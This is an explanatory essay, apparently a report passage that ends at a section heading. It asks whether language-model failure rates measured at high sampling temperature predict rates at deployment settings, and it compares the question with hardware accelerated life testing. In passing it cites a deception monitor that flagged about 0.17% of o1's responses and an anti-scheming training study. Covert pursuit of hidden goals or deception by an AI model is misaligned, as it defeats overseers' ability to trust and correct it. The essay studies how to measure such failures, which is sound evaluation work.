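# Can failure rates measured at high sampling temperature predict failure rates at deployment settings?

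## Why rare failures are hard to count, and what sampling temperature does

A language model draws each piece of its text at random from a probability distribution. The same prompt can therefore get many different responses, and a model that answers safely almost every time may still fail once in a million responses. Sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. Raising it makes unlikely responses more common, usually including the failures. It might therefore be possible to measure a very rare failure with little compute by raising the temperature until the failure is frequent, counting it there, and extrapolating back to the temperature that users get. The first two steps are easy, but the extrapolation needs a justification.

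### How a model picks a token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. Sampling temperature, written T, divides every logit before this happens. A token i with logit zᵢ gets the probability

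pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token with these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position, until the response ends.

The name "temperature" comes from physics, where the formula is called the Boltzmann distribution and relates the energy of a state to how often a system at a given temperature occupies it. Machine learning also has uses for the formula besides sampling. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) divides logits by T to train a small network on the softened probabilities of a large one.

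Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 0.

| Temperature | Token A (logit 5) | Token B (logit 3) | Token C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.20% | 1.80% | 0.0045% |
| 1 | 87.56% | 11.85% | 0.59% |
| 2 | 68.97% | 25.37% | 5.66% |

Raising the temperature never changes the order of the tokens, but it draws their probabilities closer together. Between T = 0.5 and T = 2, token A loses less than a third of its probability, token B becomes 14 times likelier, and token C becomes about 1,270 times likelier. The odds of B against A are exp(−2/T) and the odds of C against A are exp(−5/T), so the same change in T has more effect on the less likely token. Testing at high temperature is attractive because the probabilities of rare outcomes increase by the largest factor.

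Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is the limit of the formula as T goes to zero. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw. La Rosa (2026) explains in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p, and min-p keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. A token that can appear at a high temperature may therefore have zero probability at a lower one. For example, under a min-p rule of 0.05 applied after the temperature, token C survives at T = 2, where it has 8% of A's probability, but is removed at T = 1, where it has 0.7%.

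The deployment setting is the set of conditions under which users get responses, including the temperature, the truncation rule and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). According to La Rosa, the default temperatures of model vendors and of the software that runs models cluster between 0.6 and 1.0, so a test at T = 2 is well outside ordinary use.

### What direct counting costs

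The failure rate is the probability that one response counts as a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, writes it as a function of the model, the prompt and the temperature. Small changes to the prompt can change the rate a great deal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, examined a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, would answer it harmfully about once in seven million responses. For the worst of 25 innocent-looking rewordings, the estimate was about once in 700.

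A set of prompts also has a failure rate, which is the average over prompts drawn from the set. An average of one in a million could mean that every prompt fails that often, or that one prompt in a thousand fails once in a thousand responses and the rest never fail. Users would see the same number of failures overall in both cases, but a tester would look for them in different places.

The obvious way to measure a failure rate is to sample n responses at the deployment setting and divide the number of failures by n. If there are no failures, this gives an estimate of zero, which is almost certainly wrong, but the sample still provides an upper bound. If the true rate is p and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Seeing no failures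 in n responses therefore rules out any rate above 3/n at 95% confidence. Drug regulators use the same calculation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and cautions that their absence does not show that the drug doesn't cause them.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million responses without a failure. Even a rate this low may matter for a large service. Angell and colleagues give the example of a service with a million queries a day, which would produce about one harmful output a day on average. They also note that people query language models billions of times a day. At the same rate, each billion queries would produce about a thousand failures.

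Showing that a failure rate lies below some ceiling also takes fewer responses than estimating the rate, because an estimate requires seeing enough failures to average out luck. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million responses. By their formula, which requires n ≈ p/ε² responses for a rate p and standard error ε, an estimate good to about 10% needs around 100 observed failures, however rare the failure is. If the rate is one in a million, seeing 100 failures takes about 100 million responses.

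Generating and grading these responses also takes a lot of compute. In Broadwater's experiments, generating one response and judging it with a second model call used about 1,800 tokens. At that length, three million responses would use 5.4 billion tokens, and 100 million would use 180 billion. Frontier models with long chains of reasoning use far more per response. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Even establishing 10⁻⁹ as an upper bound would take three billion responses with no failures.

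Real evaluations are much smaller, typically hundreds to thousands of queries according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). With one response to each of 1,000 queries and no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million queries a day.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) collects some published examples. OpenAI ran a deception monitor over o1's responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts and flagged 0.17% of them, or about 170 responses, which is enough to estimate the rate. A study of anti-scheming training, which is meant to stop models from covertly pursuing their own goals, found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of o4-mini trained this way. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about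 0.11%, or one in 930, so the result does not show that the behaviour never occurs.

In the same paper, Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens more safely, using code whose running time leaks nothing about the secret. The original and fine-tuned models typically both produced no failures in 2,000 responses each, so nobody could tell from those samples whether the fine-tuning had helped. Settling the question by direct counting took a few hundred thousand responses.

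### Finding failures, ranking models and estimating a rate

Reichherzer and colleagues note that it would be convenient to count a failure under conditions that make it frequent and estimate from that how often it happens in ordinary use. Their method makes failures common by reversing the effect of fine-tuning on the logits. Raising the sampling temperature is simpler, since it needs no second model and often only a change to one parameter. It resembles accelerated life testing, in which engineers heat components to make them fail sooner. The question is what a tester can infer about the failure rate at the deployment setting from failure rates at one or more test temperatures, and with how much uncertainty.

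Some testers use a high temperature only to find examples of failures that they can fix, so it hardly matters to them how often each example came up. A high temperature is reasonable for this purpose, though thousands of repeated samples at an ordinary temperature also reveal failures that single samples miss. The drawback is that developers can end up fixing failures that no user will ever meet. Without truncation, any response that appears at T = 2 is also possible at T = 0.5, but it may be extremely unlikely. For example, a response that required token C from the table ten times in a row would be about 10³¹ times likelier at T = 2 than at T = 0.5.

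Finding failures also raises the statistical question of how much remains unfound. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, treat this question separately from the rates of known failures. They bound the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure testers have not yet seen, and a developer can use their method to determine when that probability is low enough to stop testing. The bound applies to deployment conditions, so a long list of failures found at high temperature does not supply it.

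Other testers want to rank models or prompts by failure rate, partly because ordinary benchmarks no longer separate good models well. Kim and colleagues found that models with more than 99.9% accuracy on variations of a school maths problem still differed by up to 2.4 times in their estimated failure rates. Such differences would take fewer samples to detect at a high temperature. Testers can rank models without extrapolating the rates themselves, but only if the order is the same at the deployment temperature, which is not guaranteed.

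If the safe token leads a single failing token by 5 logits on prompt X, and leads each of twenty failing tokens by 7 logits on prompt Y, then X is riskier at T = 0.5, failing 0.0045% of the time against 0.0017% for Y. At T = 2 the order reverses, with X failing 7.6% of the time and Y 38%, because the number of failing tokens matters more at higher temperatures. As a precaution against this effect, Broadwater used T = 1.0 only to calibrate the test and compared models at temperatures no higher than 0.8, closer to common deployment settings.

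Broadwater's Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing also shows why it helps to ask what a test is for, since it is meant to surface hidden failures, compare models and estimate failure probabilities. The name is borrowed from reliability engineering, and "accelerated" here means that repeated sampling and stress produce evidence faster. To project the number of incidents at deployment scale, Broadwater multiplies a failure rate measured at T = 0 by a number of queries. This extrapolates to a larger number of queries and involves no claim about how failures at one temperature predict failures at another.

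Estimating a deployment rate from a high-temperature count does involve such a claim. Let token C in the table stand for a failure. A thousand draws at T = 2 would give about 57 failures, while at T = 0.5 it would take about 22,400 draws on average to see one. The ratio of the two rates, about 1,270, is the acceleration factor. A tester who knew this factor could divide the rate at T = 2 by it to get the rate at T = 0.5. But the factor differs from one failure to another. For token B it is 14, and a tester who divided C's rate at T = 2 by 14 would get 0.4%, about 90 times too high.

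Counting failures at more than one test temperature helps because it shows how fast the rate falls as the temperature drops. Plotting the logarithm of token C's rate at T = 1 and T = 2 against 1/T and extending a straight line to T = 0.5 gives a predicted rate of 0.0064%. The true rate is 0.0045%, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4, which most testers would accept for a failure this rare. But this example is simpler than a real test, since it has one token, fixed logits, no truncation and no sampling error. A real response may run to hundreds of tokens, each of which changes the logits for the next, and the failures that are most common at T = 2 may not be the ones that users would see.

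## What accelerated life testing assumes

Engineers have the same difficulty with hardware. A satellite builder may get eight months to test components that must then work for 10 or 15 years, and in eight months of ordinary operation hardly any of them will fail. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, describe the usual remedy. The engineers run the components hotter, at a higher voltage or under a heavier load than they will meet in service, record the failures, and use a statistical model to work back to normal conditions. Every such test extrapolates, and the two statisticians hold that each extrapolation needs its own justification, preferably from detailed physical or chemical knowledge of how the stress affects the failure. A tester who raises a language model's sampling temperature borrows the method and needs a justification too. (Temperatures in degrees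 below refer to ordinary heat. Sampling temperature has no units.)

### The acceleration factor and the Arrhenius relation

The simplest model treats stress as a faster clock. Suppose that 10% of a batch of components fail within 1,000 hours under stress. In the scale-accelerated failure-time model, the time by which 10% fail in ordinary use is 1,000 hours multiplied by a constant, the acceleration factor (AF). The same constant converts the time by which 1%, 50% or any other fraction fail:

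tₚ(use) = AF × tₚ(stress) for every fraction p

where tₚ is the time by which a fraction p of the units have failed. If the model is right, one number turns the whole distribution of lifetimes under stress into the distribution in use.

When the stress is heat, engineers usually get that number from the Arrhenius relation, which the chemist Svante Arrhenius found by experiment in the late 1800s. It gives the rate of a simple chemical reaction as

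rate = γ₀ exp(−Eₐ / kΘ)

Here Θ is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (about 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin) and γ₀ is a constant of the material. Eₐ is the activation energy, the minimum energy that the reaction needs in order to occur. On a plot of the logarithm of the rate against 1/Θ, the relation is a straight line, and a higher activation energy makes it steeper. Dividing the rate under stress by the rate in use removes γ₀ and leaves the acceleration factor:

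AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/Θ_use − 1/Θ_stress)]

Consider a chip that operates at 55°C and is tested at 125°C, with an activation energy (Eₐ) of 0.7 electronvolts. The reciprocals of the two temperatures in kelvin, 328.15 and 398.15, differ by 0.000536. Multiplying that difference by Eₐ/k, which is about 8,124, gives 4.35, so the acceleration factor is e^4.35, or about 78. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses the same three values and gives the factor as 77. A 1,000-hour test at 125°C is therefore equivalent to almost nine years at 55°C.

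The acceleration factor depends heavily on the activation energy, which appears in the exponent. The US standards agency NIST gives an example in *Assessing Product Reliability*, where the acceleration factor between 25°C and 125°C is 133 for an activation energy of 0.5 eV and 17,597 for 1.0 eV. Even a modest uncertainty in the activation energy has a large effect. Escobar and Meeker describe an adhesive-bonded power element, designed for 50°C, for which experience suggested a value between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, so the acceleration factor for a test at 120°C could be anything from 13 to 46.

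Engineers define the acceleration factor as a ratio of lifetimes, while for a language model it is a ratio of failure rates. The two ratios are equal when the failure rate at each temperature is constant. If each response fails with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p responses on average, so a temperature that makes failures 78 times more likely divides the average wait by 78. The formula for token probabilities has the same exponential form as the Arrhenius relation, with the logit gap in place of the activation energy.

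### Keeping the same mechanism

The acceleration factor is meaningful only if units fail under stress for the same reason they fail in use, an assumption called mechanism invariance. NIST calls this true acceleration, meaning that high stress produces the failures that would have occurred anyway, only much sooner. The failures must share a cause, not just look alike, since corrosion and overheating can both leave a circuit dead.

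Examining the failed units can show what broke them, and the pattern of the data sometimes also suggests that high stress has caused a different kind of failure. Escobar and Meeker discuss a test of electromagnet insulation at five voltage levels, from about 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre, meant to predict its life at 50. On logarithmic scales, the lifetimes fell close to a straight line except at the highest voltage. Insulation engineers thought that heat had built up in the material at that voltage but not at the lower ones, and the analysts left those results out. In a test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs), a new failure mode appeared at the setting with the highest temperature and current. When engineers at first kept those data, they got physically impossible estimates of life in ordinary use.

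In both tests, the new mechanism appeared at the top of the range, and the engineers had results from several milder settings for comparison. If they had tested only at the most extreme setting, they could not have seen the results depart from a straight line. Even a straight line under stress does not show that the same mechanism operates in use, because the data stop well short of use conditions.

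Engineers also check the shape of the distribution of lifetimes. Many use the Weibull distribution, which has one parameter for how long units typically last and another, the shape parameter, for whether the risk of failure rises or falls with age. A Weibull plot scales its axes so that the fraction failed against time forms a straight line whose slope is the shape parameter. If higher stress divides every lifetime by the same acceleration factor, the line moves sideways but keeps its slope, so data from different stress levels should give roughly parallel lines. If the lines are not parallel, no single acceleration factor holds for both early and late failures.

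Parallel lines are limited evidence that the same mechanism causes failure at every stress level, since different mechanisms can produce lifetime distributions with similar shapes. Small samples also make it hard to tell whether lines are parallel. In fatigue data for a superalloy, lifetimes varied more at low stress than at high stress, but the evidence for a real difference was not strong. Escobar and Meeker still considered it reasonable to let the spread vary with stress, partly because such variation is typical of fatigue and partly because assuming a constant spread could make the predicted life at low stress too long.

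### When one failure mode hides another

Most products can fail in more than one way, and heat speeds up some failures more than others. NIST therefore advises engineers to separate failures by mode and give each mode its own acceleration factor. Pooling the modes can lead engineers to greatly underestimate the failure rate in normal use.

Suppose a chip has two failure mechanisms that both follow the Arrhenius relation exactly, one with an activation energy of 0.3 eV and the other with 1.2 eV. The table gives invented failure rates at 55°C, in failures per billion hours of operation, and the resulting rates at two test temperatures.

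| Mechanism | 55°C (use) | 105°C (test) | 125°C (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 10 | 41 | 65 |
| 1.2 eV | 1 | 273 | 1,739 |
| Both together | 11 | 314 | 1,804 |

In use, the first mechanism causes ten of every eleven failures. At 125°C it causes fewer than one in 25, and a test that ended after 25 failures would have a 40% chance of including none from that mechanism. An engineer who plotted the combined rates at 105°C and 125°C and extended a straight line to 55°C would predict 1.6 failures per billion hours, about a seventh of the true rate.

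When the rates of several Arrhenius mechanisms add up, the logarithm of the total rate bends upward as 1/Θ increases. A line drawn through two hot measurements therefore always passes below the true rate at a cooler temperature, which makes the product look safer than it is. The same could happen with a language model whose most common failures at T = 2 are not the ones that users see.

Charlie Whitman, an engineer at the statistics software maker JMP, analysed data from 48 gallium nitride transistors that a customer had tested at 320°C, 337°C and 355°C for up to about 2,100 hours. The transistors had two failure modes, the first with an activation energy of about 2.4 eV and the second close to 6 eV. The second grew more common as the temperature rose, though the first still caused more failures in the test overall. At 150°C, the temperature of interest, the predicted median life was about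 10¹¹ hours for the first mode and 10²⁵ hours for the second, so the first would cause virtually all failures.

Whitman fitted each mode separately, treating failures from the other mode as censored. A transistor that fails from the second mode after 500 hours, for example, counts as having survived the first mode for at least 500 hours. This method assumes that the modes are independent, which might not hold for a language model's responses. A response that turns to gibberish halfway through may no longer be able to become harmful, and prompts that often produce one outcome may also be more likely to produce the other.

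Whitman's results also show how uncertain a long extrapolation can be, even with the failure modes separated. For the dominant mode, the estimated probability of failure within five years at 150°C was 5 × 10⁻²², but the upper 95% confidence bound was about one in a thousand. The best estimate is useless for planning here, and Whitman recommends using the upper bound. That bound covers only sampling error within the assumed model, so it would not account for a third mechanism that never appeared above 320°C.

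### Good fits and bad extrapolations

Engineers rarely know the exact chemistry of a failure. A degradation process may have many steps, each with its own activation energy, and the Arrhenius relation describes the whole process well only if one slow step controls its speed. Escobar and Meeker call this a strong assumption that is usually impossible to verify completely, though a long record supports it for some products. They quote the reliability specialist Wayne Nelson's view that, for motor insulation, data that do not fit the Arrhenius relation are themselves suspect.

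Without such a record or a physical theory, the engineer has to choose a curve by how well it fits the data. Escobar and Meeker warn that such an empirical model may fit very well and still give nonsense when extended beyond the data. For example, in an analysis related to the LED test, adding a term that let the effects of temperature and current depend on each other improved the fit at the high levels tested. But the fitted surface curved back outside the range of the data, so the model predicted that the diodes would fail sooner in ordinary use than under stress.

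That answer was obviously wrong, but other errors can look plausible. In a fatigue test of springs, analysts estimated that 10% would fail within 900 million cycles when they used the logarithm of the spring's displacement in their model, and within 84 million when they used the displacement itself. The data favoured the logarithm but did not rule out the alternative. Escobar and Meeker recommend repeating the analysis under different assumptions because test data usually reveal only a model's most serious faults and provide little information about its accuracy near use conditions.

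The choice of scale can matter as much for a language model. For token C in the earlier three-token example, a straight line in 1/T through the measurements at T = 1 and T = 2 came within a factor of 1.4 of the true rate at T = 0.5. If the tester instead plots the logarithm of the rate against T, a straight line through the same two measurements predicts 0.19%, which is 43 times too high. Two points always fit a line, so the tester cannot tell from the measurements alone which scale is right. Here the softmax formula gives a reason to use 1/T, as chemistry does for a simple reaction.

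Shorter extrapolations leave less room for such errors. Escobar and Meeker cite Evans's opinion that acceleration factors of 10 are reasonable but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". Many working engineers accept larger factors, such as the chip maker's 77. For Whitman's transistors, with an activation energy of 2.4 eV, even the coolest test temperature implies a factor of about 160 million relative to 150°C. Raising a failure rate from one in a million responses to one in a hundred takes a factor of 10,000. Evans's number is a rule of thumb for hardware and sets no limit for language models, but a factor of 10,000 needs stronger justification than a line that fits the data well.

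### Estimating a rate or finding a weakness

The tests described so far are quantitative accelerated tests, which engineers use to predict lifetimes or failure rates. They generally know in advance which failure modes they are studying and have some theory or experience that connects the stress to the failure rate. Engineers use qualitative accelerated tests to find weaknesses in a design. In a highly accelerated life test (HALT), for instance, they combine severe stresses such as vibration and rapid temperature changes, then find the cause of each failure and decide whether to fix it.

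Highly accelerated life test (HALT) results are a poor basis for predicting a failure rate. The test stresses may have no known relation to those in use, and engineers change the product in response to what they find, so the units that failed no longer represent the ones they will sell. *More Pitfalls of Accelerated Tests* (Meeker and two co-authors, 2013) lists trying to predict life from a HALT as a common mistake.

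Even testers who only want to find things to fix have to ask whether each failure could happen in use. Escobar and Meeker recount a case from Nelson's 1990 book in which a manufacturer made a costly effort to remove a failure mode that was caused by high stress and would never have occurred in use. A developer who trains a model against failures that appear only at T = 2 could waste effort in the same way, and the training might also change the model's behaviour at ordinary temperatures.

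Severe stress can also miss real failures. Alexander Porter, an engineer at the testing company Entela, describes valves that failed only between −20°C and −30°C and worked well above and below that range. A test at one or two fixed temperatures, even extreme ones, would probably have missed the problem. Porter responded by varying all the stresses at random and applying them together. This makes unexpected failures easier to find, but it gives no simple way to calculate how often customers would encounter them.

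### Raising the use rate instead of the stress

Engineers can often speed up a test without making conditions harsher. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a bearing in a washing machine's agitator, with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, or 16 a day, the median falls to roughly ten months. The acceleration factor is 112/8, or 14, and the median life is still about 5,000 loads.

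This calculation assumes that running the machine more often does not change how many loads the bearing survives, which engineers call reciprocity. But a toaster that gets no time to cool between cycles may fail after fewer of them, and some copying machine parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster. Use-rate acceleration also does little for products that already run almost all the time. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* gives the example of computer servers, whose failures engineers have to provoke by other means.

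Repeated sampling of a language model is acceleration by use rate. A tester can collect as many responses to one prompt in an hour as users might request in a year. Much of the acceleration in Broadwater's Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing works this way. Reciprocity is easier to defend here than for a toaster because, if the weights and settings stay fixed and no memory carries over between conversations, the thousandth response comes from the same distribution as the first. The tester still has to choose prompts that resemble the ones users send, just as a washing machine test needs realistic loads.

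Sampling faster saves calendar time but does not reduce the number of responses needed, just as the bearing needs 5,000 loads at either speed. Raising the sampling temperature changes the distribution each response is drawn from and makes each response more likely to fail. It is therefore comparable to raising heat or voltage in a hardware test, and it requires the assumptions about mechanism and extrapolation that repeated sampling avoids.

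### Tests with a pass or fail result

The time at which a bearing fails is informative because bearings wear. A language model with fixed weights does not wear out, and a tester learns only whether each response failed. The closest engineering equivalent is what Escobar and Meeker call an accelerated binary test, in which the engineer records only whether each unit failed. In their data on an electronic device, none of 30 units had failed by the end of the test at 10°C, the temperature of use, compared with 10 of 100 at 40°C, 9 of 20 at 60°C and 14 of 15 at 80°C. The original test also recorded when the units failed, but an analyst could use the counts alone to fit a curve relating the proportion of failures to temperature.

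Hardware engineers often have to extrapolate in time as well as in stress, from months of testing to years of service. Binary outcomes avoid the extrapolation in time, because a response is complete when the model stops writing. But they also rule out the check with parallel lines. If responses to a prompt are independent and each fails with a fixed probability, the number of responses before the first failure follows a geometric distribution at every sampling temperature. For rare failures, a Weibull plot of these waiting times would have a slope of about one at both T = 0.5 and T = 1, even if entirely different mechanisms caused the failures. The tester has to read the failed responses to find out whether the kind of failure has changed.

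Software engineers met this kind of problem long before language models. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, pointed out that software faults are present from the start and do not develop through wear. Failures look random because the inputs arrive at random. If the probability of failure per input is constant, the calculation is the same as for repeated responses from a language model. (A language model adds a second source of randomness, since the same input can fail on one draw and succeed on the next.)

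Butler and Finelli use "accelerated testing" to mean feeding inputs to a program faster than they would arrive in service, which is again use-rate acceleration. They considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that failure rate, a flight control system that handles ten inputs a second, tested at the same speed, has an expected time to first failure of 1.14 million years. For a system that receives one input a day, the expected testing time falls to about 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. They saw little practical use in this, because designers cannot choose how often a flight control system receives inputs, and checking an answer often takes longer than computing it.

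Butler and Finelli were also sceptical of extrapolating from less reliable software. A common proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, on the assumption that they would fail independently. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still reveal none. When researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicted. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments on ordinary software could disprove such a model but never validate it for extremely reliable software, because nobody can observe enough failures in such software.

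For language models, how strongly this argument applies depends on how rare the failure is. A tester who predicts a rate of one in a million from high-temperature samples can, at some expense, check the prediction on a few prompts by drawing tens of millions of responses at the deployment setting. If the predicted rate were one in a billion, the check would take tens of billions of responses, and the tester would be close to the position Butler and Finelli described.

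## Fixing the deployment setting and the definition of failure

Before drawing any samples, a tester has to decide which deployment settings the prediction is for and what counts as a failure. The tester should write both decisions down, because otherwise they can be adjusted later, even unintentionally, until the extrapolated rate looks right.

### The parts of the deployment setting

The failure rate depends on the temperature, the truncation rule, the order in which the software applies them, and the system prompt. It also depends on the limit on response length, because a failure that would have come after the cut-off isn't counted. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled four small open models on 876 harmful requests, at four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five random seeds each. The experiment used no system prompt, no truncation and a limit of 512 tokens. Those choices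 make the effect of temperature easier to see, but a product with a system prompt and top-p sampling could have quite different failure rates.

Many current models also reason at length before they answer, and developers can set how much. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that leaves out the effort level runs at high effort on Claude Fable 5.2 but at medium on Claude Opus 5.5. A tester who switches between these two models without setting the level therefore changes the effort as well as the model. Fable 5.2 also has safety classifiers that can decline a request, and a developer can have an older Claude model answer the declined requests. The tester then has to decide whether to measure the failure rate of Fable 5.2 alone or of the whole product, including the classifiers and any older model that answers in its place.

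### Who can change the temperature

As of December 2026, outside testers cannot change the temperature of several leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings from their requests unless reasoning is off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no option to turn reasoning off. The same rule applies to requests for token probabilities, which would otherwise let a tester calculate some failure rates without sampling. GPT-6.1 Terra can run without reasoning, so a tester could raise its temperature in that mode. But Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so a test without reasoning would provide little evidence about its failure rate at the default setting.

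Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k when using Fable 5.1 or 5.2. On Amazon's cloud, 1.0 is the only temperature customers may set for Fable 5.1, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts other values, since Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that text generated with them might not carry the company's watermark.

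A sampling setting that is silently ignored is harder to notice than one that causes an error. In a blog post for developers, Schmalbach cites Google's migration guide as saying that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests with these settings but ignore them. A tester who asked for T = 2 would get ordinary responses and might conclude that temperature does not affect the failure rate. The tester could detect the problem by sampling one open-ended prompt many times at a low and a high temperature and comparing how much the responses vary.

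Some developers also warn against low temperatures. In its prompting guide for Gemini 3, Google Cloud advises keeping the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, especially in mathematics and reasoning. But in a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a user complains that at 1.0 the model makes unrequested changes to code. Because a product may not follow the developer's recommendation, the tester needs to find out which temperature it uses. If looping becomes more common as the temperature falls, as Google's warning suggests, a test at high temperature will underestimate how often it happens at a lower deployment temperature.

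Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set the temperature and the truncation rule, choose which is applied first, and read the logits. Outsiders who want to run an accelerated test will mostly have to use an open-weight model or an older commercial one, unless a developer gives them special access.

### When truncation makes a failure impossible

Truncation can invalidate the extrapolation even when the evaluator has full control of the settings. Suppose the software applies the temperature and then a top-p rule of 0.95 to the three tokens from the earlier example. The table gives their probabilities before truncation.

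| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.0045% | A |
| 1 | 87.6% | 11.9% | 0.6% | A and B |
| 2 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% | A, B and C |

At T = 1, tokens A and B add up to 99.4%, so the software removes C. At T = 2, they add up to 94.3%, just short of the threshold, so C stays. A failure that needs token C therefore occurs in 5.7% of draws at T = 2 and never at T = 1. At T = 0.5, A alone passes the threshold, so the software removes B as well.

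Measurements at high temperature don't reveal this. Token C's rate is 5.7% at T = 2 and 11.1% at T = 3, and a straight line in 1/T through those two points predicts 0.75% at T = 1. That is close to the 0.59% rate the model would have without truncation, but with truncation the true rate is zero. The rate drops from 5% to zero at about T = 1.89, where A and B together reach 95%, so a tester who never samples below T = 2 will miss the drop. The error makes the model look less safe than it is, which is better than the reverse, but it could still lead a developer to reject the safer of two models.

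The order of the two steps matters because a top-p rule applied before the temperature always uses the probabilities at T = 1. It keeps A and B at every temperature, so C never appears in the test either. Top-k also keeps the same tokens at every temperature, since temperature does not change their ranking. Under any other rule, a tester with access to the logits can get the same protection by finding, at each step, which tokens the rule would keep at the deployment setting. The tester then samples only from those tokens at the test temperature, so every failure in the test is also possible in deployment.

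Light truncation can be enough to remove a rare failure. For example, a top-p of 0.99, which AWS allows for Fable 5.1, would remove token C at T = 1. Truncation would almost certainly remove a failure that depends on a single token with a probability of one in a million, but it can keep a failure that is about as rare and spread over several tokens. Suppose a failure takes five unlikely tokens in a row, each with a probability of 6% against 94% for the favourite. The whole sequence has a probability of just under one in a million, yet a top-p of 0.95 keeps all five tokens because the favourite alone falls short of 95%.

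### Why temperature zero is a special target

Some products use greedy decoding (T = 0) to make their responses repeatable. A straight line in 1/T can't be extrapolated to this setting, because 1/T grows without limit as T approaches 0. In the ideal case, the model always gives the same response to a prompt, so the failure rate for that prompt is either 0 or 1.

Failure rates at higher temperatures can be a poor guide to whether the response to a prompt will fail at T = 0. If a safe token leads a failing one by 0.1 logits, the failure rate is 47.5% at T = 1 and zero at T = 0. If the failing token leads by the same amount, the rates are 52.5% and 100%. A few hundred samples at T = 1 would barely distinguish the two cases, while in principle one response at T = 0 is enough to tell them apart. For a set of prompts, the failure rate at T = 0 is the share of prompts whose greedy response fails.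 The tester can estimate this share directly, which requires many prompts instead of many responses to each.

Real systems do not always give the same response to the same prompt at T = 0. Larsen found that all five greedy responses to a prompt were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen says the likely cause is how graphics processors handle floating-point numbers when they process requests in batches. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double precision, for example, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ is 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. When a processor adds the same numbers in a different order, the logits shift slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then continues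 from a different token.

This variation depends on the hardware and software, and perhaps on how many other requests the system is handling. It does not come from the softmax formula, so failure rates at higher temperatures cannot predict it. Larsen names software settings that enforce strict determinism, but results from a test that uses them apply to the product only if the product uses them too. If a product runs at T = 0, the tester should sample at T = 0 on the system that serves users.

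*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get less noisy results, unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature. For example, a true/false test might have single-token answers and, at T = 1, probabilities of a correct answer spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions would then be 1/12. Taking one answer per question adds sampling noise with an average variance of 1/6, for a total of 1/4. The tester can reduce this noise by taking more answers per question, or remove it by using token probabilities.

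At T = 0 every probability rounds to 0 or 1. This removes the sampling noise but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, which more answers to the same questions cannot reduce. The minimum variance is now three times what it was at T = 1, and the result is no more precise than one answer per question at T = 1.

In Miller's second example, the probabilities of a correct answer at T = 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The same model has an error rate of 33% at T = 1 and 25% at T = 0.

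### Defining failure by mode

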